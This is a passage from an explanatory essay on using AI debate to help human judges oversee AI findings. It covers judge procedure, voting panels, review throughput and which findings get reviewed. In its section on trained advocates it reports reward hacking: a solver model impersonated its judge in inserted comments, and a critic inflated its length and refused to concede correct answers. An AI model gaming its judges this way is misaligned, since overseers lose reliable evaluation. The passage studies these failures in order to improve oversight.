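A rerun is especially useful because its result doesn't depend on who proposed it. In the coding experiments, a critic could name an input on which the proposed program failed, and anyone could run the program on that input. A briefing could require every objection to include such a test, or a record to look up, wherever one exists.

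The supporting material can be very long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a judge's effort by counting only what the judge reads, however long the transcript is. The whole log and all the code can go into an appendix as long as each objection comes with the exact location to check.

Some knowledge will not fit this scheme. Khan and colleagues note that a strong model may know things it cannot easily cite, and that their method may not carry over to questions that draw on a whole scientific literature.

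### The judge's procedure

The director could write down an answer before opening the briefing. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, psychologists' term for measures that interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures with 199 people who had to swap one ingredient in a meal to lower its carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

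These measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A busy director may therefore skip the step unless the form requires it.

Newer experiments don't settle whether recording an answer before a debate helps. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence rating before every debate and consultancy session, so their experiments cannot show whether asking helped. In the small investment study by Reicherts and colleagues, people who wrote out their reasoning beforehand built slightly better portfolios. Recording an answer takes about a minute and makes it possible to track how often briefings change the director's mind and, once the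 results are in, whether the changes were for the better. It could also make the director defend the first answer, so it is probably better to note a probability privately than to announce a verdict.

The advocates can write each round at the same time, as in the studies by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, so that speaking order doesn't favour one side. A coin toss can then decide whose text comes first on the page. Khan and colleagues' human judges showed little bias towards either answer position when they read debates, and more when they saw only the question and the two answers, which suggests that order may matter less when readers have evidence to go on.

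Judges should also be able to abstain when their confidence is low, but this can leave many cases undecided. A 75 percent confidence threshold kept 65 percent of the verdicts in Khan and colleagues' static debates. In Carro and colleagues' pooled sample, an 85 percent threshold kept only 28 percent of the verdicts, and those were less reliable. An organisation therefore has to set its threshold from its own past briefings.

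### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They formed 72 groups, each made up of three people who had read the same debate, and combined the verdicts each person had given alone. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it (p = 0.028). With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, the same gain of 14 groups.

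Most of that rise probably came from the debate, not the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, individuals were right between 54 and 63 percent of the time after a debate. If three people are each right with probability p and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each judge is right 59 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 63 percent of the time, a gain of only four points over one judge. At the 70 percent accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' judges, the gain would be about eight points. Real gains may be smaller, because judges who read the same debate can be misled by the same bad argument.

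Voting also works badly when most of the group starts with the same mistake. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 44 percent of the time in groups where at least two of the three judges held a false general belief about the topic, and 86 percent of the time in the other groups. Three engineers who have all watched four additives fail therefore make a poor panel, and a chemist from another project might add more than the third engineer.

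Discussion after the debate did not help. After small groups talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, their members' accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, accuracy rose by three points, a gain that could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose by five. A panel should therefore vote privately before anyone talks, and perhaps not meet at all. Discussion might still help when members have seen different records, which this experiment did not test.

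### Advocates trained to win

Developers can train advocates on the verdicts of an AI judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this with a small model, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. Advisers trained without an opponent seemed to quote less, and their judge did not become more accurate.

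Kenton and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent prevents *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems and rewarded it when the judge, a weaker Gemini model, accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever the solver lost.

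Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did so about 90 percent of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

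The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left too little room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. An objection from a critic trained this way is therefore weaker evidence that the solution is wrong.

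Neither study used human judges. The debaters' success with one AI judge closely predicted their success with another (correlation 0.98, compared with 0.51 for advisers trained alone), but people may respond to different things than AI judges do. It would be prudent to test trained advocates on human readers, using findings whose outcome is known, before using them for real decisions.

### How many findings fit into a day?

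Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes, with three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 verdicts, or at least nine minutes each, so 11 minutes seems a fair starting point. At that rate, one person could judge 43 findings in eight hours without a break, or 32 in a more realistic six hours.

In general, the number of findings a team can judge in a day is

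mT / kt

where m is the number of people, T is the minutes each of them spends judging, k is the average number of judges per finding and t is the length of a session. If all five members of a panel judge every finding, they get through no more findings than one person does. A compromise is to start with one judge and call in the other four only when that judge is unsure. The table assumes six hours of judging each, and also shows the results for the director's half-hour sessions.

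| Arrangement | Findings per day at 11 minutes | At 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 32 | 12 |
| Five people judging different findings | 160 | 60 |
| Five people judging every finding | 32 | 12 |
| One judge, and four more when the first is unsure (35% of findings) | 68 | 25 |
| One judge, and four more when the first is unsure (72% of findings) | 42 | 15 |

The 35 percent comes from Khan and colleagues' confidence threshold, and the 72 percent comes from the stricter threshold in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Calling in extra judges selectively therefore doubles a panel's output when first judges are usually confident, but increases it by only about a third when they usually aren't.

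These numbers are probably optimistic because they leave out the time it takes to open records or wait for a rerun. Rahman and colleagues' participants also averaged only about nine debates each, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well someone would judge their thirtieth finding in a day.

Shorter sessions may be possible. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words, which takes two or three minutes to read, and Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions did not improve accuracy. But a director who skips the log to save eight minutes misses the most important part of the briefing.

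### Which findings, and who picks them?

No organisation can hold a briefing on everything its AI systems produce. Anthropic's main code repository takes in 30,000 changes a day, and if each person judged 32 a day, judging them all would take more than 900 people. When a test is easy to run and a mistake is easy to undo, running the test is better than arguing about the change.

Suppose 5 percent of findings are wrong. A briefing stops half of the wrong ones that the director would otherwise accept, but also makes the director reject 3 percent of the right ones. If a wrong acceptance costs $200,000 and a wrong rejection costs $50,000, the average benefit per briefing is

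0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000 − 0.95 × 0.03 × $50,000 ≈ $3,600

which easily pays for half an hour of the director's time. For a small software change, where the two mistakes might cost $500 and $100, the benefit is about $10. Eleven minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour costs $11.

Which findings the judges review can matter more than the format of the briefing. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 findings, 50 of them wrong, and five judges have time to review 160. A random 160 would include about eight wrong ones, so even perfect judges would catch only about eight. If a separate AI model picks the 160 most doubtful findings and 30 of those are wrong, judges who catch half of the errors they see will catch 15.

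The system that produced the findings should not be the only one to choose which get a briefing, because it may be most confident where it has overlooked something. The director can set rules in advance, such as requiring a briefing for every finding that would start pilot production. A model from another developer can flag doubtful findings among the rest, and any staff member should be able to request a briefing on any other finding.

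Some errors will escape all of these filters, so someone also needs to fully test a random sample of the findings that had no briefing. If 20 such findings all turn out to be right, the error rate among the rest could still plausibly be as high as 14 percent. If 100 all turn out to be right, it is probably below 3 percent. Each test of a battery additive would take seven weeks, though many cells can cycle at the same time.
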